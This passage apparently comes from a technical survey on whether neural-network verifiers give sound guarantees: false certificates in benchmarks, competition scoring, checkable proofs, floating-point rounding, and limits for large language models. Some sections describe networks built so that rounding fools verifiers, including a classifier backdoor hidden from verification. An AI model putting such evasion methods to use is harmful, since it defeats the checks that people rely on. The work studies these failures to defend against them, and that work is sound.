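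All the errors from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each block of pixels with its average. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which treated each block as starting where the last one ended. The blocks in these networks were spaced differently, so the library calculated limits for a different network and gave no warning. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

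Marabou's 2023 version issued 29 false certificates, 19 on the 20 vision-transformer boxes with hidden violations and 10 on a network that uses tanh, a smooth activation function. Marabou's developers suspected that its link to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, caused the errors, but the exact cause remains unknown.

A verifier that certifies nothing scores zero in the table, whether or not its proofs would be sound. On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou certified none of the boxes, with or without planted violations, so their zeros there are not evidence of soundness.

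The benchmark can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test when the benchmark would expose them. In one experiment, the verifier skipped a random share of its subproblems. On the four networks used, no false certificate appeared until that share reached at least 38%, so a verifier that ignored a third of its cases would have passed. In another, the computed bounds were made too narrow, and the first false certificate appeared at a reduction of 26%. Real bugs that affect only a few rare cases could easily go undetected.

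### Scoring the annual competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, tests far more tools and networks. Its 2026 main track had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks.

A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but a tool is penalised for a false certificate only if another tool submits a violation that the organisers can confirm. Otherwise the false certificate earns 10 points, just as a true one would. False certificates therefore raise a tool's score on average if the chance of exposure is below one in 16.

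The vision-transformer benchmark is still vulnerable to this. Its designers removed almost all properties for which an attack found a violation, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 a tool called ACT certified all 200 of the benchmark's properties, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, certified 123. On a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, ACT certified only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN certified 127. ACT's 200 certificates may all be true, but no tool found a violation of those 200 properties, so the organisers were no better able to check the certificates than they were to check Marabou's in 2023.

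### How close is close enough?

Some disputes arise from tiny numerical differences. In 2025 the organisers found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing an error of one millionth.

The change had a large effect on the photograph benchmark of 200 questions. The tool NNV received credit for 190 "holds" verdicts and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations, so at least 19 questions must have received both answers. NNV won the benchmark with no penalties under exact scoring, but had 19 penalties and scored zero with the tolerance.

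The competition's own version of SoundnessBench produced similar contradictions. Under exact scoring, α,β-CROWN received credit for finding a violation on all 50 questions, yet NeuralSAT received credit for certifying 12 of them and CORA for certifying 18. With the tolerance, the total number of wrong results rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

A tolerance can also make a true certificate look false. Suppose a network's lowest score over a region is 0.0000005 and the property requires a score above 0. The property holds, but with a tolerance of one millionth, a tool could submit the lowest-scoring input as a violation. Allowing inputs slightly outside the region has the same effect, because the specification doesn't cover them.

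The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

- The submitted input must lie exactly within the specified region.
- If the network's output on the organisers' reference software violates the property exactly, the violation counts in full, and tools that answered "holds" lose points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still earns 10 points, but the other tools lose nothing.

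This protects a true certificate from a near miss, but two contradictory answers can still both earn points. In a benchmark of 50 questions about a car's cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 certificates, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question earned credit for both a certificate and a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the choice of reference software makes such borderline results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

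### How many answers were wrong?

The results for the main track of each competition were as follows:

| Tool | Wrong in 2025, exact scoring | Wrong in 2025, with tolerance | Wrong in 2026 | Accepted "holds" verdicts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | did not enter | 0 | 1,947 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 1,639 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1,586 |
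| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1,028 |
| Bright | did not enter | did not enter | 0 | 1,026 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | 878 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 | 799 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 683 |
| n2v | did not enter | did not enter | 0 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 | 544 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 | 254 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | 204 |

These counts include violations that a tool reported without valid evidence, so they are not counts of false certificates. Agate's 955 errors are the clearest example. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the violating inputs the tool submitted, and Agate received credit for no violations. A tool that makes such an error wastes an engineer's time, but it does not declare an unsafe network safe.

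NeuralSAT's 94 errors may be mostly of the same kind. It made 86 of them on a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, where it received credit for 573 violations and the best tools found 662. Adding the 86 errors to NeuralSAT's 573 gives 659, close to the best tools' total, as one would expect if the organisers had rejected 86 real but badly documented violations, though the published totals do not prove this.

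In the 2025 figures, every tool gains as many errors under the looser rule as it loses accepted "holds" verdicts. The tolerance therefore turned 433 certificates from correct to wrong, 382 of them from SobolBox. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extremes, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound.

Vibecheck finished second in the 2026 competition without a recorded error. Its two developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write the program over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including linear relaxation and branch and bound, with a possibly new way of running branch and bound on graphics processors. Its result shows that AI can write a verifier that competes with tools built over many years. Its soundness, like that of most of its competitors, rests on its methods and on tests of the code.

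### Why agreement between tools is not proof

A property's certification is more believable if it comes from five verifiers than from only one, but their agreement is still test evidence, and the tools may share a mistake. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use the same library. Before it was fixed, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which came first and second in 2025, both certified the same nine false properties of one average-pooling network, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

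A clean record in the competition has the same limits as any other test record. Vibecheck had 1,947 accepted certificates in the main track of 2026 and no known errors. If those certificates were a random sample of its future work and someone had checked every one, its rate of false certificates would be at most about 0.15% at 95% confidence. Neither condition holds, because many of the certificates are impossible to check and the next user's network may contain a type of layer that the competition never included.

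Questions with independently known answers help with the first problem. One competition benchmark turns 100 logical formulas into networks, in much the same way as the proof that verification is NP-complete. A network contains a violation only if its formula has a solution, which is true of half the formulas. The benchmark's author knew which half before any verifier ran. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. These networks have only one hidden layer and no pooling, so the benchmark could not have revealed the library's error.

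Another kind of test examines a verifier's intermediate results. At each layer, a verifier calculates limits that should contain every value the network can produce there. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values fall within these limits. A value outside them exposes a bug even when the final verdict is right. The test takes little compute, but it can miss an error that affects only unsampled inputs.

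### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier that answers "violated" can supply an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the violation. *Proof production* makes "holds" verdicts checkable too. The verifier outputs a proof that no violation exists, and a much simpler program, the *proof checker*, checks each step. Users then need to trust only the checker and the description of the problem. A bug in the verifier can still produce an invalid proof, but a sound checker will reject it.

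The small network from earlier sections shows what such a proof can contain. It computes y = 1.5 − h1 − h2, where h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x) and x lies between −1 and 1. The property is that y stays above 0. The proof lists three inequalities:

1. h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, from the straight line above the first neuron's graph;
2. h2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, from the line above the second neuron's graph;
3. 1.5 − h1 − h2 ≤ 0, which is what a violation would require.

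Adding all three inequalities cancels x, h1 and h2 and leaves 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false, so no violation exists. The checker has to confirm that the first two inequalities are valid for the stated range of x, and then do one addition.

In general, the proof lists a multiplier for each inequality, to be applied before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some set of non-negative multipliers will produce an impossible statement of this kind. Checking the multipliers takes only arithmetic, even if finding them took a long search. When the verifier has split the problem into cases, the proof must include a set of multipliers for each case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

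In 2022 Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz published a version of Marabou that produces proofs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. The checker is much simpler than the verifier, but a user still has to trust its code and its rounding.

Proofs can become very large. A verifier that splits 20 neurons in every combination creates 1,048,576 cases. With 1,000 multipliers per case, the proof contains about a billion numbers and takes up about 8 gigabytes. Better formats can help, but if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some true properties have no short proof in any format that a program can check quickly.

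Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Removing unused steps.** Verifiers record many intermediate results in case they need them later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes those that the final proof does not use.
- **Proving the property on a smaller network.** *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that a simplified network has the property. The second shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original, for example because its safety score is never higher. The original must then have the property too. The paper describes this as work in progress.
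- **Using the proof to shorten the search.** Suppose a verifier rules out the case where neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all active, and the proof never mentions neuron 2. The verifier can then also skip the case where neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is not.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the third idea in a verifier that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a proof-producing solver for logical formulas. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that already has an independent checker. In the paper's tests, it produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and performed much better than other tools that give comparable proofs.

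Isac and colleagues count only a handful of verifiers that produce proofs that can be checked, and most of these use their own formats. The fastest tools in the competition have so far had to supply evidence only for violations. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal. This requirement would change the competition more than any adjustment to the penalties, because a tool could no longer earn points for a certificate that nobody can check.

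### Proving the rules and the programs correct

A checked proof supports one verdict on one network. One can also prove once and for all that a verifier's rules are sound.

A solver can check the rule that a ReLU's output never rises above the line b(z − a)/(b − a) when its input z lies between a and b, where a < 0 < b. It searches for values of a, b and z that meet these conditions but make max(0, z) greater than the line. If z is 0 or more, the output exceeds the line only when z > b. If z is below 0, it does so only when z < a. The conditions exclude both cases, so no such values exist and the rule is sound for every ReLU in every network.

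Asking the same question reveals a faulty rule. Suppose a developer leaves out part of the formula and writes bz/(b − a). With a = −1, b = 1 and z = 1, the line gives 0.5 but the neuron's output is 1. A method published in April 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages* automates soundness proofs for such rules.

Developers have to state their assumptions to write proofs of this kind. The average-pooling rule in auto_LiRPA was correct only when each block started where the previous one ended. An attempt to prove it for every spacing would have failed and revealed the missing condition. But a proof about the rule would not have revealed an error in the code that implements it.

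To rule out coding errors as well, developers can write the program in a *proof assistant*, a system that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The theorem to prove is

if certify(network, region, property) returns "holds", then every input in the region has the property.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer, like the general argument for over-approximation, but every line of the program must now satisfy it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such a proof as nearly infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large library that runs on several kinds of hardware. A proof checker is more practical to prove correct because it is small. The same paper describes the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification, written in a language that let its developers both run the program and prove it correct.

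Even then, some parts remain outside the proof. Engineers call these the *trusted base*:

| Method | Errors it can exclude | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an ordinary checker | mistakes in the verifier's search and in outside solvers | the checker's code and arithmetic; the translation of the network and specification into inequalities |
| Proofs with a verified checker | the above, and mistakes in the checker | the translation, unless the theorem covers it; the proof assistant; the compiler and hardware |
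| Soundness proofs for the rules | mistakes in the mathematics | all the code that applies the rules |
| A fully verified verifier | mistakes in the mathematics and the code | the statement of the theorem; the proof assistant; the compiler and hardware |

Errors in the translation are easy to overlook. If the checker reads an average-pooling layer with the same faulty code as the verifier, it will accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Giving the checker separately written code for reading the network reduces this risk. So does comparing the outputs of the original network and its translation on some inputs, though this is again only a test and can miss errors.

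Many soundness theorems also assume exact real arithmetic. A checker can meet this assumption by calculating with fractions, since every weight stored in a computer is a fraction, but the fractions get longer as they are multiplied. A standard 32-bit weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, and an exact product of ten such weights can have 240. Exact arithmetic is manageable for a checker that only has to add up inequalities, but it is much slower than the rounded arithmetic that lets leading verifiers examine thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

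## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the deployed one?

Most soundness theorems are about the mathematical network, which computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds almost every result. A certificate carries over to the deployed network only if the margin is larger than the effect of the rounding. With ordinary training and 32-bit arithmetic, the margin is usually large enough, but a verifier that ignores rounding cannot confirm this, and an adversary who chooses the weights can make the effect of rounding enormous.

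### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion), but just above that only every second one. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2^53. The result of adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 therefore depends on the order:

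- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0;
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

The exact sum is 1. If this sum were a safety score that had to stay above 0, the mathematical network would meet the requirement, but whether the deployed network met it would depend on the order in which it added the terms.

In shorter formats this happens with much smaller numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 = 2,048. A single neuron may add up hundreds of products. Graphics processors add them in parallel groups whose arrangement depends on the hardware and software. Even ten numbers can be grouped for addition in 34,459,425 ways.

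Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15, but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

### Rounding inside the verifier

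Rounding can lead to a false certificate in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic may lead it to certify a false claim about the mathematical network. Or the proof may be correct for the mathematical network, but the deployed network may compute a different function because it rounds.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimiser. They looked for images that MIPVerify certified with almost no margin, then tried tiny changes inside the certified region on five implementations of the same network. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a violation that MIPVerify had ruled out. One fast convolution method, with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. Errors in either the verifier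 or the network could push such a close score past the threshold, and the experiment does not separate the two.

The incomplete verifier CROWN did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the borderline versions, because its looser bounds require some spare margin. This protection was accidental, and CROWN also gave wrong results when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves.

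Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced much larger errors. They designed a small network with violations, and MIPVerify missed the violations in all 8,500 variants they tried, with each of three optimisers. Rounding error made the verifier analyse a network with completely different behaviour, so the decisions were far from borderline. They also gave a digit classifier a backdoor that verification would not detect. Very small changes to the weights defeat this particular attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

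A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic by *rounding outward*. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value lies between them. For (2^53 + 1) − 2^53, the addition gives limits of 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the subtraction gives 0 and 2. This interval is wider than necessary, but it contains the exact answer, 1.

Few verifiers do this. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, list the main exceptions:

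- DeepPoly and its relatives round outward on both ordinary and graphics processors. They are incomplete, and tools that pass the remaining cases to an ordinary optimiser may lose the guarantee.
- PyRAT rounds outward only on ordinary processors. Its graphics version relies on PyTorch, a software library that gives no control over the direction of rounding.

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot presented their own solver, JET, which rounds outward on both kinds of processor. It combines interval propagation with branch and bound on the inputs, and works backwards from the definition of a violation to shrink each part of the region.

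Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine networks built from logical formulas, allowing five minutes for each and turning off attacks, the separate searches for violations. JET found violations in two networks and ran out of time on the other seven. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each falsely certified both of those networks, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to rounding. With its normal competition settings, which include attacks, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark. The test is too small to show how common such errors are, but it shows that a good attack can hide a weakness in the proof method. It also shows that outward rounding can leave most cases unsettled, since the CPU version of PyRAT, which rounds outward, settled only one of the nine.

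### When correct bounds miss the deployed value

Outward rounding protects a claim about the mathematical network. Szász and colleagues distinguish this from what an engineer needs:

- A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its limits always contain the exact output of the mathematical network, even though the verifier itself computes with rounding.
- A verifier is *practically sound* if its limits always contain the output that the deployed network actually produces, even if the order of operations varies from run to run.

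Interval propagation with outward rounding is theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues prove that its limits also contain the deployed value if the verifier and the deployed network perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. This holds because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the verifier's lower limits for two numbers are no higher than the deployed values, then the sum of the limits, rounded down, is no higher than the deployed sum. The same argument applies to upper limits and to every later operation.

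If the verifier and the deployed network perform operations in different orders, the verifier's bounds may exclude the deployed value. A verifier that calculates (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 does so without rounding, so both its bounds are 1. A deployed network that calculates (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 returns 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Greater precision in the verifier does not help and can make the problem worse, because a narrow 64-bit interval around the exact answer may exclude the result of a 32-bit calculation.

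To test this, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment in which they run, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested, including the theoretically sound ones. A theoretically sound verifier could correctly certify the mathematical network while the deployed network gave different answers in a particular environment. The attacker must control the weights and know something about the deployment, so these attacks are not evidence that ordinary networks often fail this way. But they show that a theoretically sound verifier is not enough for a regulator or customer checking a network from an untrusted supplier.

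### How much margin does rounding use up?

An engineer can allow for rounding by subtracting a worst-case error from the margin. Suppose the safety score is a weighted sum of 784 pixel values. Each product goes through one rounding when it is calculated and at most 783 more as the products are added. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, and let S be the sum of the products' absolute values. Leaving aside results too large or too close to zero for the format, the total error is at most

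((1 + u)^784 − 1) × S.

This limit holds for every order of additions.

Let S be at most 100 throughout the region, and let the computed score at one input be 0.5, with a Lipschitz constant of 10. In exact arithmetic, the certified radius is 0.5/10 = 0.05. With rounding, the computed score may be too high at the tested input and too low at another, so the engineer has to subtract the error limit twice. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^-24 and the error limit is about 0.0047. The certified radius is then

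(0.5 − 2 × 0.0047)/10 ≈ 0.049,

which is about 2% smaller. The result depends heavily on the number format:

| Format | Largest relative error u | Margin used up | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2^-53 | 0.00000000002 | 0.050 |
| 32-bit | 2^-24 | 0.0093 | 0.049 |
| 16-bit | 2^-11 | 93 | none |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 2^-8 | about 4,000 | none |

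Actual errors are usually much smaller than these limits because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. The 16-bit network may therefore be safe, but this method cannot prove it.

### Certificates for floating-point execution

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends this calculation to deep networks. A Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding on its own, since rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method therefore keeps the constant L of the mathematical network and limits the rounding error separately. Let D_k be the limit on the total error after layer k. It follows the rule

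D_k = α_k × D_(k−1) + β_k,

where α_k is slightly more than the layer's maximum magnification factor and β_k is the new rounding error in that layer. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

At the last layer, these limits give two error terms. E_ctr limits the rounding error in the margin at the tested input, and E_ball limits it at every other input in the neighbourhood. If m is the margin that the deployed network computes, the method certifies a radius ε when

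m − L × ε − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0

for every competing class. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with activations that need no rounding, such as ReLU, and excludes smooth functions such as tanh.

Murray tested the method on 10,000 images from each of three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks used 32-bit arithmetic:

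| Images | Radius | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | Average extra margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 9% |
| Colour photographs | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 109% |

The extra margin for rounding is equivalent to losing a radius of roughly 0.01 for digits, 0.02 for clothing and 0.15 for photographs. For photographs, the average margin is larger than the radius to be certified. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images.

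An engineer can recover some of the loss by running the network on the tested image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. The difference between the results, plus a tiny bound on the 64-bit error, can replace most of the worst-case E_ctr. The engineer cannot measure E_ball this way, because it covers infinitely many inputs. With this change, 25.6% of the photographs were both classified correctly and certified, compared with 36.0% when Murray ignored rounding.

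Each check took about a millisecond. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that runs the checks is ordinary Python without such a proof, so its code must be trusted. The theory also assumes standard rounding. Deployments that mix precisions or use faster convolution algorithms perform different calculations and may need a separate analysis.

### Fixed-point networks

Engineers can also remove floating-point arithmetic from the deployed network. A *fixed-point* network stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/16, and calculates with integers. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits in the integer type. For example, the sum of 784 products of signed 8-bit integers is less than 13 million in absolute value, so it fits in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion.

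Fixed-point networks still round, but by a simple rule that a verifier can reproduce. In the version that Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum a and returns

clamp(round(a), 0, C).

Here, C is the largest number the neuron can store, and the clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above C with C. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate this arithmetic bit for bit into a mixed-integer program, so the optimiser works on the function an integer processor will compute.

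With steps of 1/16, the small network y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has only 33 possible inputs from −1 to 1. A program can check them all, and the lowest score is 0.5. Larger networks have too many inputs for this, and Debbas and colleagues note that exact methods for fixed-point networks are slow and scale poorly.

Floating-point networks are even harder to analyse exactly, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains one reason. In fixed-point addition, each binary digit of the result depends only on the digits in the same position and the carry from the previous position. Floating-point addition must first align the two numbers, which may have very different scales.

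An engineer can verify the original network and calculate a limit on how far the fixed-point network's output can differ from it, instead of verifying the fixed-point network directly. If the original network's score is at least 0.5 throughout a region and the fixed-point score stays within 0.2 of it, the fixed-point score is at least 0.3 there. Debbas and colleagues calculate such limits with *zonotopes*, sets that represent how errors in different neurons depend on one another. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the more precise of their two methods gave error ranges 70% to 85% narrower than an earlier method's for the two smallest regions, but the earlier method was more precise for larger ones. Their simpler method was nearly 300 times faster on average.

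Converting a trained network to integers with fewer digits changes its behaviour and may reduce its accuracy. Engineers therefore have to test the converted network's performance as well as verify its safety.

### Fixing the order or checking the code

A team that wants to keep floating-point arithmetic can fix the order of operations, as some software libraries do. Some training systems record rounding decisions so that a different processor can repeat them exactly. *TAO* (2025) reports that both approaches slow the computation and take considerable engineering work. It also describes FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which an existing system adds its numbers. A verifier can then add in the same order, as the interval guarantee requires.

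Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* criticises for having no formal definition of what its operations compute. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a formula. Two programs can therefore both follow the format and still round differently.

Another approach, in principle the most direct, is to verify the program that will run, including its number formats and library functions. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural-network code, all with known answers, and the tools were not ready for the task. On average, they gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs, incorrect ones for 3%, and no verdict for the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one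 layer at a time.

### When the gap matters

Rounding is negligible when the margin is many times the worst-case error. Murray searched around certified test images for violations of certificates that an exact-arithmetic certifier had issued for three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks. The search found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray did find false certificates for specially chosen inputs, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. The search could have missed violations, but for such a network with a comfortable margin, a poor specification or an inaccurate sensor is a greater risk than rounding.

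Certifying the same networks in this way became unsafe once Murray altered them to make their rounding errors about a million times larger. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 digit images, but the search found violations near 24 of the accepted images, even though the certifier itself made no rounding errors. For colour photographs, the search found violations of 7.9% of the certificates. A certifier that considers only exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

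Low precision is a concern even without an adversary. Murray found false certificates for the ordinary networks at radii of up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic, thousands of times larger than the radii in 32-bit arithmetic. Very small margins are a problem in any format, so the annual competition needs a tolerance rule for near misses.

Adding a guessed margin does not restore the guarantee. Jia and Rinard considered verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, but pointed out that a particular network's rounding error may exceed any margin chosen in advance. They recommended stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover. A certificate for a deployed network then has to specify the number format and the permitted ways of carrying out each operation, as well as the weights.

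## Can zero-violation guarantees be had for large language models?

No verifier in 2026 can certify that a large language model never gives a harmful answer. The models are far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" to put in the specification. Undecidability does not rule out such guarantees, though some writers cite it as a permanent barrier. Developers currently rely on learned classifiers, whose error rates are low but not zero. A system that contains a language model can still have a zero-violation guarantee if a small program that has been proved correct checks every action the model takes.

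### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It is a *transformer*, a type of network whose *attention* layers combine information from different parts of the input. The competition results that Ladner and colleagues report give a good picture of how far verification is from such models:

| Network | Parameters | Result of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN |
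|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (the safeNLP benchmark) | about 4,000 | proved 418 of 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | proved 123 of 200 properties |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | proved all 18 properties |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model | 7.6 billion | not in the competition |
| Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025 | about 1 trillion | not in the competition |

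Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times larger than VGGNet16 and at least 13 million times larger than the vision transformers. The transformers are the better comparison because language models share their design. The vision transformers' designers kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep so that verifiers might be able to verify them. These models classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the properties let each colour value change by just one shade in 255. The designers also removed the easiest properties, so those that remain are harder than a typical one.

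Memory is one limit on the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verified a network with about a billion weights, nearly all in one layer. The weights took up 4 gigabytes, but verifying a batch of 2,048 inputs needed almost 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. More processors can therefore hold larger networks, but the number of cases an exact verifier may have to consider still grows exponentially.

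### Why attention and depth loosen the limits

An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, which an ordinary ReLU network never does. Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

The right-hand side contains no product of q and k, so linear relaxation can use it, but the bound can be very loose. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper bound on qk is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, this equals 3, although qk is −1. A second upper bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but equals 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where qk is again −1.

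An earlier method always used the first limit. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of the two limits in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, and adjust the weights to get the tightest final result. Any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also a valid upper limit, so the method is sound whatever the weights are.

They tested it on classifiers of up to six layers that label a text as positive or negative, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model adapted to the same task. On six-layer models, it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But on one of the two data sets, the average time rose from 6 seconds for a one-layer model to 974 seconds for a six-layer one.

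Errors in the limits also grow from layer to layer. To reduce communication between processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear limits inside a network with plain intervals. On classifiers of handwritten digits, this lowered the final lower limits by less than a ten-millionth for a two-layer network, up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. The limits were still sound, but one lowered by 792 can hardly be used to prove anything. Linear relaxation throughout the network loses less at each layer, but language models often have dozens of layers. If each of 80 layers doubled the excess width, it would grow by a factor of about 10^24.

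### Which prompts, and which answers?

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try essentially every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that tried a billion a second would need 10^91 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

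A verifier that can read the weights can check a whole region of inputs at once instead of trying prompts one by one, but that region has to contain the prompts of interest. For images, small changes to every pixel define a natural region, but words can't be changed by small amounts in the same way. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and Liu and colleagues certify every point within some distance of one word's embedding. They acknowledge that such a region may contain few real words. A synonym can also lie outside it.

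The safeNLP benchmark uses more meaningful regions. It takes sentences from two collections, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. It rewords each sentence in several ways and draws a box around the embeddings of all the versions. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box. It succeeded for 39% of the boxes. Even when the proof succeeds, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that computes the embeddings.

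Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a simpler machine with finitely many states that existing tools can analyse. Their conversion covers one-layer transformers and needs a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. For strings of up to two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table already has 10 billion rows. The automaton only approximates the original model, so a proof about the automaton would apply to the model only with a proved limit on the difference between them.

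The property is harder to specify than the region. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody can write out the set of all harmful answers. They list three substitutes: a blacklist of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier and a human judge.

A zero-violation guarantee is easy for a language model of any size if a violation means producing a token on a blacklist. Software can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero before sampling each token, so no prompt can make the model produce one. But dangerous instructions need not contain any particular token, so this guarantee has little to do with harm. Using a classifier to define violations comes closer to the intended meaning, but a proof that the model never produces an answer the classifier labels harmful would inherit the classifier's mistakes.

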